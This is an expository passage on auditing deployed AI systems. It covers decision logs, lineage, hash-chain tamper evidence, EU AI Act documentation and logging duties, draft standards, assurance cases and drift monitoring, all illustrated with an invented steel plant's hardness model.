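A log needs to record the version of each document a model retrieves, because the version can affect a decision more than anything the model does. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying the old policy because a reviewer had not yet approved the new one for their document store. As a result, customers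 went through a check they no longer needed. Internal auditors found the problem, but the system's own monitoring did not. A log that named the policy without its version would not have shown the auditors that the agents were using the old one.

In a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want developers to record agents' reasoning traces as well, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The plant should keep the reasoning text because it can help an investigator decide what to test. But the text may leave out real influences, so the plant should log it as an output, like the recommendation.

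### Logs that nobody could connect

The credit system's second fault, probably a common one, was that every tool the agents used kept a log, but the entries didn't include the applicant's case number. So an auditor who started from a refused applicant couldn't reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind that refusal.

Guda and colleagues fixed this by requiring every tool call to carry the case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the full chain of calls from that number alone. The team had to change and retest every existing tool, so they conclude that a company should design case numbers into its tools before building them. The system was in production, but the evidence is a practitioners' account of a single deployment, with confidential records and no count of the cases the auditors tried.

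The paper also proposes checking the records before a decision takes effect. A program gathers every entry for the case and tests five rules, including that each action carries the case number and that each policy was in force at the time. If anything is missing, the case goes to a person. The invented plant could have stopped batch 431 with a similar rule that blocks automatic release when the log has no raw reading for one of the inputs.

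Guda and colleagues prove that their check passes exactly when all five rules hold, but the proof assumes that every tool call goes through the logged path. If an engineer's script calls a tool directly, the call isn't logged and the check can still pass. They call this the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

### Lineage: from the decision to the training data

The entry for batch 431 names version 14 of the regression, but it doesn't contain the coefficients or explain where they came from. Lineage is the recorded history of the data, code and earlier versions behind a model, and it works through identifiers that lead from one record to the next:

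batch 431 → configuration 9 → regression version 14 → training run 226 → code version 8c1f2e and dataset snapshot 2026-02-28

The configuration record shows the cut-off and which model was used. The model registry, a catalogue of every version the plant has put into service, contains that model's coefficients and shows which training run produced them. The record of that run contains its settings and results, and identifies the exact code and the frozen copy of the data it used.

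An engineer who follows the chain for batch 431 might find that 310 of the 9,400 batches in the snapshot also had filled-in oil readings. In that case, the model learned its oil coefficient partly from temperatures that nobody measured. The engineer can also use the same identifiers to trace forward from the snapshot, listing every model trained on it and every batch those models released with a filled-in reading, so that the plant can test or recall those parts.

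A decision can't be traced reliably if an identifier in its record can come to refer to a different model. An entry that names the "latest" model no longer identifies the one used after a newer model is released, and a version number has the same problem if someone can replace the file behind it. The registry should therefore store a fingerprint of each model file, which the system can recalculate and compare whenever it loads the model.

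The chain is longer for language models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) includes the base model, its fine-tuning data, any human feedback, the prompts and the document index, each with its own version. If the base model comes from a supplier, the plant's chain may end at the supplier's version number.

They also record human decisions in the same log as the technical events. These might include an *approval* of a model for use, a *risk waiver* that allows a temporary exception to a control, or an *attestation* that the company has a licence for its data. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons. A company can then set rules that cover both kinds of entry, such as requiring a logged approval before any deployment. On the invented line, the log would show who decided it was acceptable to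 fill in a missing oil temperature.

### Detecting a changed record

That person has an obvious motive to edit the entry for batch 431 in September. A *hash chain* can make such an edit visible. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In the chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry itself and the hash before it:

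h(t) = H(h(t−1), record(t))

record(t) is the entry at position t and h(t) is its hash. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits, starting from a hash of 1. The records are three predicted hardnesses, written without the decimal point. After the complaint, someone changes the first prediction from 50.5 to 51.5 to make the release look safer.

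| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 | 536 | 515 | 546 |
| 2 | 498 | 114 | 498 | 424 |
| 3 | 521 | 055 | 521 | 665 |

If the forger changes only the record, anyone who recalculates the first hash gets 546 instead of the 536 in the file and knows that the entry has changed. If the forger also writes 546 into the file, the second entry's stored hash of 114 no longer matches, because it was calculated using 536. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash up to the end of the log.

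A forger with full access to the file can do that in seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. But the last hash will have changed, from 055 to 665. An outside copy of the last hash is therefore as important as the chain itself. If the plant had sent that hash to its customer every evening, the customer could compare it with the one now in the file.

The toy function is also weak because it would give records of 1,505 and 505 the same first hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

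Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256 and suggest adding digital signatures or an external timestamping service. In the simplest version of their design, the log is a single file with no outside copy. Someone who can rewrite that file can recalculate the chain, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes. Their claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log is therefore too strong for this version.

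Even a chain with an outside copy doesn't prove that the records are true or that the log is complete. It would preserve a false oil temperature of 78 °C just as well as a real reading. If the scoring program crashes and never writes an entry for batch 432, the chain connects the entries on either side. Serial numbers reveal when someone has removed an entry, but they don't reveal this gap because the missing entry never received a number.

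To find missing entries, the plant needs a count from a source other than the log. If the furnace controller registered 212 loads in a week and the log has recommendations for only 210, two loads are missing from the log.

### An audit trail without a field test

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that their design can work. It records training runs through a short addition to standard training software, and requests to a running model by intercepting them. Managers type their approvals and waivers at a command line. The library writes all of this to one file, and a checking program reports how many entries it examined and where the first mismatch is.

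In one of the paper's two invented cases, a bank's AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators use the log to look up which version, prompts and settings were in use at the time and who had approved them. They would still need to interview staff and study other logs to find out why the customer got that advice. The paper acknowledges that a log can show the order of events without showing that one caused another.

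The demonstration shows that software engineers can add this kind of logging without rewriting their systems. The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no timings. Nobody tried the log on a real complaint or gave it to auditors, and the paper calls for field experiments. The account by Guda and colleagues comes closer to a field test, although of a different design. The hard part there was getting every tool to use the same case number, which a hash chain doesn't help with.

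### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same for the logs under its own control and to monitor how the system operates. Other laws can change the retention period. For the uses listed in the Act, these duties now apply from December 2027.

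The invented plant's steel line isn't a listed use, but the plant's ranking of its operators could be. If the supplier ran the ranking software on its own servers, the supplier would hold most of the logs, and the plant might find during a dispute that it had almost none. The plant's contract with the supplier should therefore give it access to the logs.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, which Bengio and colleagues count as part of a baseline on which regulators are converging.

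The legal minimum of six months can also be too short. The part from batch 431 cracked after six months and two weeks, so a plant that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the entry 13 days earlier.

### Two draft standards

The drafts prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 fill in some of the detail. Where the harm is irreversible, CEN would require the company to keep its logs beyond the Act's minimum period, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which might take years for steel parts.

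CEN's draft also explains what traceability means under Article 12. The logs have to record enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The engineer needed more than this for batch 431. A log could arguably meet that description without letting a rejected job applicant find out which facts counted against them.

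ISO/IEC 24970 requires the organisation to choose which events to log according to risk, rather than prescribing one list for every system. The technical documentation has to justify the choice and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. On the invented line, the safe response is to hold the batch. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so the first choice of events will need revision.

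Neither text was final in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had reached enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry began on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The standard could be published sooner, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

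Publishing a standard has limited legal effect by itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply only after a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. A company building its logging now can use the drafts as a checklist, but it can't rely on them as a legal defence.

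### Privacy and trade secrets

A detailed log also records how people work. The entries for the invented line would show how fast each operator moved each batch and which warnings each supervisor ignored, and managers could use them to build the ranking of slow workers. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs for surveillance and recommend that the company log every access to them. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become a target for attackers, because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls.

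The plant can replace names with codes such as S-12 and keep the list of codes elsewhere, under stricter access. Operators' notes are harder to handle because they may mention people by name, and the plant may later have to delete the notes. Deleting text from a hash chain would make every check after that point fail. The log can therefore hold a hash of each note, with the note in a separate store, so that the plant can delete the note without breaking the chain.

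Keeping only a hash after deleting the text has two drawbacks. First, if the plant hashed a short item such as a name, anyone with a list of its 40 operators could hash each name and find the match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the plant keeps the number secret and deletes it with the text. Second, a hash can confirm that a surviving copy of a note is genuine, but nobody can recover the note from it, so once the text is gone the plant can't rerun the language model on that batch. The plant should keep the notes for as long as it wants to be able to replay decisions.

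A similar method helps with trade secrets. The supplier of the invented language model may refuse to show its training records to a steel plant. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, together with the model version and hashes of the relevant files. The plant can't read those files, but the supplier can no longer replace them unnoticed. If a court later orders the supplier to produce them, an expert can check that they are the same files. Until then, the plant has to trust what the supplier says they contain.

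### Log everything, or a sample?

The invented plant can store a full log of every decision, though storage is often the first objection to detailed logs. It makes 10,000 batches a year. At two kilobytes per batch, the regression's log takes up 20 megabytes a year. The generative version's log, with full prompts and retrieved passages, might need 100 kilobytes per batch, or one gigabyte a year.

A bank with five million chatbot conversations a day would produce about 180 terabytes a year at the same size per conversation, and might prefer to keep one conversation in a hundred. A sample like this works reasonably well for finding patterns. If a fault affects 300 conversations, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if a customer complains about one particular conversation, there is a 99% chance that the bank has no record of it.

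Sampling therefore suits bulky material such as second-by-second sensor data, while every decision that affects someone should get at least a short log entry. The company can also save more detail when something looks risky, such as when a score is close to the cut-off, an input is missing or a supervisor overrules the model. ISO/IEC similarly allows more frequent logging during a cyberattack.

Triggers like these catch only the problems someone foresaw, and they make trouble look more common than it is. If the plant saved full sensor data only for batches within a point of the cut-off, it couldn't tell how often the thermometer drops out across all batches. It should also save full data for a small random sample of the other batches.

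The remaining sensor data could be deleted after 30 days. The second-by-second oil temperatures for batch 431 might then have been gone by mid-April, but the short entry, with its warning about the filled-in reading, would still have been available in September.

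## Which documents does an auditor need about a model?

The log for batch 431 shows that version 14 of the regression worked as designed, but not whether the design was good. An auditor would also want to know why the plant chose a cut-off of 50, whether anyone tested the model in hot weather, and what its developers knew about its weaknesses. Somebody has to write this information down separately, preferably before the model goes into service.

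### The file, in reading order

Each document in the file supports a different claim. An auditor new to the plant can start with what the model is and who owns it, then move on to the evidence.

| Document | Claim it supports | What would show it to be inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The plant knows which models it runs, where, and who owns them | The line runs a model or version that isn't on the list |
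| Intended use and limits | The plant uses the model only for the job and conditions its developers had in mind | The limits are too vague to exclude any batch, or the log contains batches outside them |
| Data description | The training data resemble the batches the model will meet | Filled-in values appear as measurements, or nobody can explain why some batches are missing |
| Design choices and rejected alternatives | The developers had good reasons to prefer this model | They never tried a simpler model |
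| Validation report | Someone independent of the developers found the model accurate enough | The developers picked the test batches, or set the pass mark after seeing the results |
| Explanation report | The explanations are true of the model, and supervisors understand them | It contains sample charts but no reruns and no tests with supervisors |
| Approvals and change history | Someone with authority accepted this version and its known faults | The approval is later than the first use, or a change has no new test behind it |

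Some faults show up only when the auditor compares documents. Suppose the file for the invented tree ensemble gives its intended use as "all batches on line 2". According to the data description, nearly all transfers in the training data took between 9 and 11 seconds, but the plant's procedure allows up to 15. The intended use therefore includes transfers of 11 to 15 seconds, for which there is almost no training data, even though none of the documents contains a false statement.

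The validation report might state that the ensemble caught 95% of soft batches. If that means 19 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. A report that gives the percentage without the count is therefore inadequate.

Rejected alternatives are easy to leave out of the documentation because nobody needs them to run the line. But suppose the developers tried the regression first and dropped it because its average error was 0.2 hardness points larger. A metallurgist who read this could ask whether a 0.2-point improvement justified choosing a model that ignores slow transfers.

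The change history has to cover the whole system, because a history that tracks only model versions will miss a change to the cut-off.

Extensive documentation can still contain little evidence that the model works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts compliance checks into controls, such as procedures and documentation, and tests, which measure how the system behaves, and treats the two as complementary. Confirming that an operator can take over from the system is a control, and comparing the system's confidence scores with its actual performance is a test. An auditor who checked only the controls could find out who is responsible for the ensemble, but not how many soft batches it misses.

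### Where the standard formats came from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset explains why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and how it is distributed and maintained. On the invented line, an honest account of the cleaning would have revealed the 310 batches with filled-in oil readings.

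*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model card, a short document that covers a model's details, intended use, performance measures, training and test data, ethical considerations and caveats. Its most useful feature is the breakdown of results by relevant groups and conditions, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of them. The plant's card could give separate results for summer and winter, and for thick and thin parts.

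A system card describes a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. Meta published some in 2022, including one on how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023. AI companies now use the name for their safety reports on new models, and some of these reports are over 200 pages long. The developer decides what to include, so a system card may report hundreds of tests but none that resembles the task an auditor is checking, such as judging a batch of steel.

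Component inventories, or "AI bills of materials", grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a program. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for these lists, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. An entry can include a component's supplier, version, licence and fingerprint. If someone finds a security flaw in a software library, the operator can quickly check whether its AI system uses that library. The inventory is inadequate if it omits a component of the running system, and even a complete inventory is no evidence that the model is accurate.

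Even a perfect datasheet and model card would leave gaps in a plant's file, because neither format requires the developers to list the alternatives they rejected, name who approved the model, or test its explanations.

### Technical documentation under the AI Act

Providers of high-risk systems must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, under the European Commission's *Article 11*, which includes the July 2026 amendments. It has to demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities what they need to assess this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system:

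1. A general description, including the intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use.
2. How the provider developed the system: its general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the data, any pre-trained components from other companies, human oversight, planned changes, tests and cybersecurity.
3. The system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people and its foreseeable unintended outcomes.
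4. Why the performance measures suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Changes over the system's lifetime.
7. The harmonised standards applied, or a description of what the provider did instead.
8. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system complies.
9. The plan for monitoring the system after its release.

This covers most of the seven documents. It is strong on testing because the responsible people must date and sign every test report. The fourth point is also valuable because it should stop a provider from reporting overall accuracy for a model whose rare mistakes are what matter.

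Annex IV is weaker on explanations. The provider must describe the measures that help users interpret the outputs, but the annex doesn't explicitly require evidence that an explanation matches the model. A provider could probably comply by describing its SHAP charts without testing their fidelity. The provider must also record its decisions about trade-offs, but perhaps not the models it rejected.

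Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the same elements on a simplified form from the Commission. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems, must accept that form.

The steel plant probably wouldn't have to write any of this for its hardness model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control isn't a safety component. The hardness model could still be one if its failure would endanger health and safety, for example by letting a soft part into a lifting hook. But the Act's product route would apply only if the model were also part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or were such a product itself, and the parts leave the factory without the model.

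### The form for general-purpose models

Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the language model underlying the plant's generative version, have a separate duty to document them. The Act's Annex XI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, lists what the documentation must cover, starting with the tasks the model is meant to perform. The required detail can vary with the model's size and risk profile.

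The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can use to meet their legal duty to document a model. Its fields cover the model's architecture and size, release dates, licence, intended and prohibited uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The form also marks which items are for the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build systems on the model. Those companies should receive their items without having to ask, while the authorities have to request theirs.

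If the plant built its own system on such a model, it could learn from the form which inputs the model accepts and which uses its licence forbids, but not how often the model releases soft steel. The code is voluntary, and following it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

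### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor also needs to know whether the organisation produces these documents routinely or wrote them just before the audit. Management system standards address this.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, including policy, responsibilities, risk assessment and improvement. It applies to organisations that develop AI and to those that only use it, and both can be certified. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard wasn't fully aligned with the AI Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a new standard.

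That standard is EN 18286. Its October 2025 draft, part of which appears in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives. The draft has clauses on documented information, validation, data, suppliers, changes and serious incidents. An annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 system can build on it.

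CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the EU's Official Journal published a Commission decision citing it. At that time it was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the others were still in development. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the quality management duties in Article 17, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

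A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed compliant in how it runs its organisation. The presumption doesn't cover the accuracy, logging or human oversight of a particular system, for which the other standards are still missing, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the standard "changes everything". A provider could follow it carefully and still have a poor model that is well documented. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about a company's management, and an auditor who wants to know whether a particular version of a model works still has to read its validation report.

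### An assurance case

A complete file can contain several hundred pages and leave the auditor to work out how they show that a decision is safe. An assurance case makes that argument explicit. It starts with a top claim, splits it into supporting claims, and links each one to evidence. It also records reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft, usually calling them "safety cases".

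The top claim has to be precise enough to fail. The invented plant would like to claim that at most one released batch in a thousand is soft. If the true share of soft batches is p, the chance of finding none among n randomly chosen releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, that chance drops to 5% only when n is about 3,000. A laboratory that tests 1,000 released batches a year would need three years, and by then the plant would probably have replaced the model. So the plant settles for a weaker claim, which needs about 600 tests without a soft batch:

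*Line 2 can release batches on the model's recommendation without a laboratory test first, because at most one released batch in 200 is soft.*

| Supporting claim | Linear regression | Tree ensemble | Generative version | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model works from real readings | Raw sensor log and calibration records | The same | The same, and a check that each note belongs to the right batch | The oil thermometer may drift between calibrations |
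| Released batches are rarely soft | 600 tested releases, none soft | 600 of its own releases | 600 of its own, with the sampling settings used in service | Only 40 of the 600 were from July or August |
| The line holds every batch with a transfer over 15 seconds | Test of a separate rule, because the formula gives 52.2 at 16 seconds in normal conditions | Test of the same rule, because no tree uses transfer time | Test of the same rule, because the model can cite the limit and still recommend a release | The crane timer failed twice last year |
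| Supervisors know when to overrule the model | What-if test using the slip of points lost | What-if test using counterfactuals confirmed by reruns | What-if test using effects measured in repeated runs, not the model's written reasons | Nobody in the test had a batch waiting |

The claims and most of the doubts are the same in all three cases, but the evidence differs and doesn't carry over from one case to another. If the plant replaces the regression with the ensemble, the 600 tests of the regression's releases no longer support the second claim, because the ensemble will release some batches that the regression would have held back.

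Drafting the third claim also reveals that none of the three models reliably enforces the hold that the plant's procedure requires after 15 seconds. The plant needs a separate line of code to enforce it, whichever model it uses.

The plant needs to decide how to handle each doubt. It could test more summer batches, limit the top claim to batches with oil below 75 °C until it has done those tests, or accept the doubt, in which case a named manager should sign for it. Several small doubts can add up. If the four supporting claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%.

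The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved. Recording doubts in the case is a partial remedy if someone other than the author can add them. An auditor should be suspicious of a case that lists no open doubts.

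### How complete and accurate is published documentation?

Studies of public documentation have mostly found large gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about external testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself.

In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the indicators and the companies had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happened after models were released.

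*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, the sections an auditor needs most. A companion study by Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with about 8% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

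All of these studies measure whether information is present, which is much easier to check than whether it is true. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) checked accuracy for one item, the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the licences were missing, and over half of those listed were wrong. Anyone can look up a licence at the source, so descriptions of how people collected or cleaned the data are probably no more accurate than the licence entries.

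A company may keep better documents in private than it publishes, so these figures don't show what an auditor would find. But Verma and colleagues describe similar problems inside companies. Developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once, and the rules for it are less clear and less strictly enforced than in healthcare. An auditor should therefore check a sample of statements against the system itself. For the invented plant, the auditor could trace ten entries in the data description to the original sensor records.

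### When the plant buys the model

A plant that buys its model usually can't see the training data or the code, so much of the documentation has to come from the supplier, and the plant should ask for it before signing. The EU's July amendment offers a useful template, even for buyers it doesn't cover. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by changing its purpose, the original provider generally has to supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. A provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that customers must not make its system high-risk, so a buyer should check the terms for this restriction.

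The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The invented plant could put the same three items into its contract and add some of its own:

- the exact version of the model, with 30 days' notice of any change and the right to keep the old version during that time
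- a description of where the training data came from, with a warranty that the supplier had the right to use them
- full test reports, including the cases the model got wrong
- permission to probe the model and to show the results to an auditor
- the same documents for any model the supplier bought from someone else

A small plant may not get all of this from a large online service with standard terms. The plant then has to rely more on its own tests, or use the model for something less important.

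How much the plant can learn from testing depends on the type of model. If it bought the linear regression as a closed service, it could work out the constant and all three coefficients, apart from rounding, from four well-chosen runs, for example by running a normal batch and then changing one reading at a time. It could then check every statement the supplier had made about the formula. It can't recover the ensemble's 300 trees so easily, but it can run a grid of oil, transfer and furnace readings and map where holds turn into releases. A language model that reads free text has far too many possible inputs to map, so the plant can test only a sample.

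For all three, the plant should keep a set of its own past batches that the supplier has never seen, and test the model on them again whenever it changes. Suppose the set includes 30 soft batches, and an updated model releases four that the old version held but holds none that the old version released. The new version misses those four. But if both versions were equally good overall, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the update is worse in general. Because soft batches are rare, the plant should save the readings and notes from every one it finds.

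Tests on steel can't show whether the supplier trained the model on stolen data or tested it honestly. For those questions, the plant has only the supplier's documents and warranties. A warranty may entitle the plant to compensation if a statement proves false, but an auditor should still record the statement as a supplier's claim that the plant hasn't verified.

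## How should a deployed model be monitored?

Before the invented steel plant stopped testing every batch, its laboratory tested 600 batches that the regression had released and found no soft ones. Those results reflect the oil, the steel, the supervisors and the model as they were at the time, and any of these can change.

The inputs may change, for example because a hot summer warms the oil. Engineers call this *data drift*. The UK PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* uses the term "operating boundaries" for the range of data on which a bank measured a model's performance, and banks should assume the model is riskier outside that range.

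The relation between inputs and outcomes may change too, which engineers call *concept drift*. If the mill delivers steel with less carbon, the same oil, furnace and transfer time might give a hardness of 49 instead of 54, although every input reading would still look normal.

People may also start using the model differently. A supervisor who studied every recommendation in January may accept each one within two seconds by June, or a manager may start using the predicted hardness to set prices. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) makes a model's owner responsible for reporting misuse to the bank's oversight committee, even if the owner has little control over the users.

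A supplier can also replace a model that the plant bought. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, sound practice includes continuing to monitor a bought model, even if the supplier never shows the bank the code.

There is no agreed way to monitor deployed models. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with government, industry and academic experts for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They found agreement that monitoring after release was necessary, but best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still "nascent". How often to monitor and how much to automate remained open questions.

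### Six checks, each with an owner

A monitoring plan should state who looks at each result, what counts as a problem and what happens next. The invented plant handles about 200 batches a week and normally holds six of them. Its plan might look like this:

| Check | Owner | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Maintenance engineer | Any missing reading, or a failed calibration | Block automatic release and repair the sensor |
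| Input drift | Process engineer | Stability index above 0.1 for a month's batches | Find the cause within a week and test extra batches from the groups that grew |
| Output distribution | Process engineer | No holds in a week, or more than 12 | Check the sensors and recent changes the same day |
| Performance | Head of the laboratory | One soft batch among the tested releases; three in the last 600 | Investigate after one; return to testing every batch after three |
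| Stability of explanations | Model developer | A changed explanation for any of 50 stored batches | Find out what changed, and repeat the what-if test with supervisors if needed |
| Human overrides | Production manager | Supervisors overrule under 1% or over 10% of holds in a quarter | Interview the supervisors and test the batches they released |

The plant should set these thresholds in advance, like any other criterion, and work out how often each alarm will go off by chance. If the true share of holds stays at 3%, the weekly count will cross its limits about once in two years, which is tolerable.

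The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected. An overlay is a correction applied to the model's output. The plant could raise its cut-off from 50 to 51 within minutes and keep it there until the engineers find the fault.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input into groups and compares each group's share of recent cases with its share when the developers built the model:

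PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose the oil on the invented line has become warmer.

| Oil temperature | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57 °C | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 57–60 °C | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| 60–63 °C | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
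| Above 63 °C | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.127 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no group can cancel out another. The coldest group contributes most because its share halved.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, trace the usual cut-offs to a book by Lewis. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one, and anything higher means a substantial one. By that rule, the oil shows a small change.

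These cut-offs have a weak statistical basis, because they stay the same however many cases and groups there are. With four groups and *m* batches, the index exceeds roughly 7.8 ÷ *m* by chance one time in twenty. For a month of 800 batches, this threshold is about 0.01, so an index of 0.127 almost certainly reflects a real change. For one day of 30 batches, the threshold is 0.26. An engineer who calculated the index daily would see values above 0.1 on about two days in five even if nothing had changed. With ten groups, the threshold more than doubles.

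Replacing the rule of thumb with a significance test doesn't solve the problem, because the test can show that something changed but not whether the change is big enough to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would call the change important.

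The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty, as the coldest one might be in August. Analysts often avoid this by entering a small share instead of zero, but the choice of share is arbitrary and can dominate the result. That group alone contributes 1.05 to the index if the plant enters 0.1%, and 0.57 if it enters 1%.

Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain, the *overlap*, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. For the oil it is 10 + 25 + 30 + 20 = 85%. A production manager can understand it without knowing logarithms, and it can still be calculated when a group is empty. The plant still has to choose a threshold, based on the consequences of missing a change.

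### Harmless drift, and damage without drift

An index of 0.127 for the oil may not matter. If its average temperature has risen from 60 °C to 62 °C, the regression's predictions have fallen by 0.2 points, and most batches are still far above the cut-off of 50. Refitting the model would cost money and could introduce new mistakes.

The data recorded about customers can change while their actual risk stays the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats customers with several recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender checks everybody's record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry even though nobody has become a worse risk. The index can't distinguish this from a real change in the customers, so somebody has to investigate.

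Damage without drift is more dangerous. Suppose the oil thermometer on the invented line starts to read 15 °C too low, and the oil cooler uses the same thermometer. The cooler keeps the reading at 60 °C while the oil is at 75 °C. The parts lose about 1.5 points of hardness, but the drift index for oil temperature stays near zero. The plant would need a second thermometer, a calibration or a hardness test to discover the fault.

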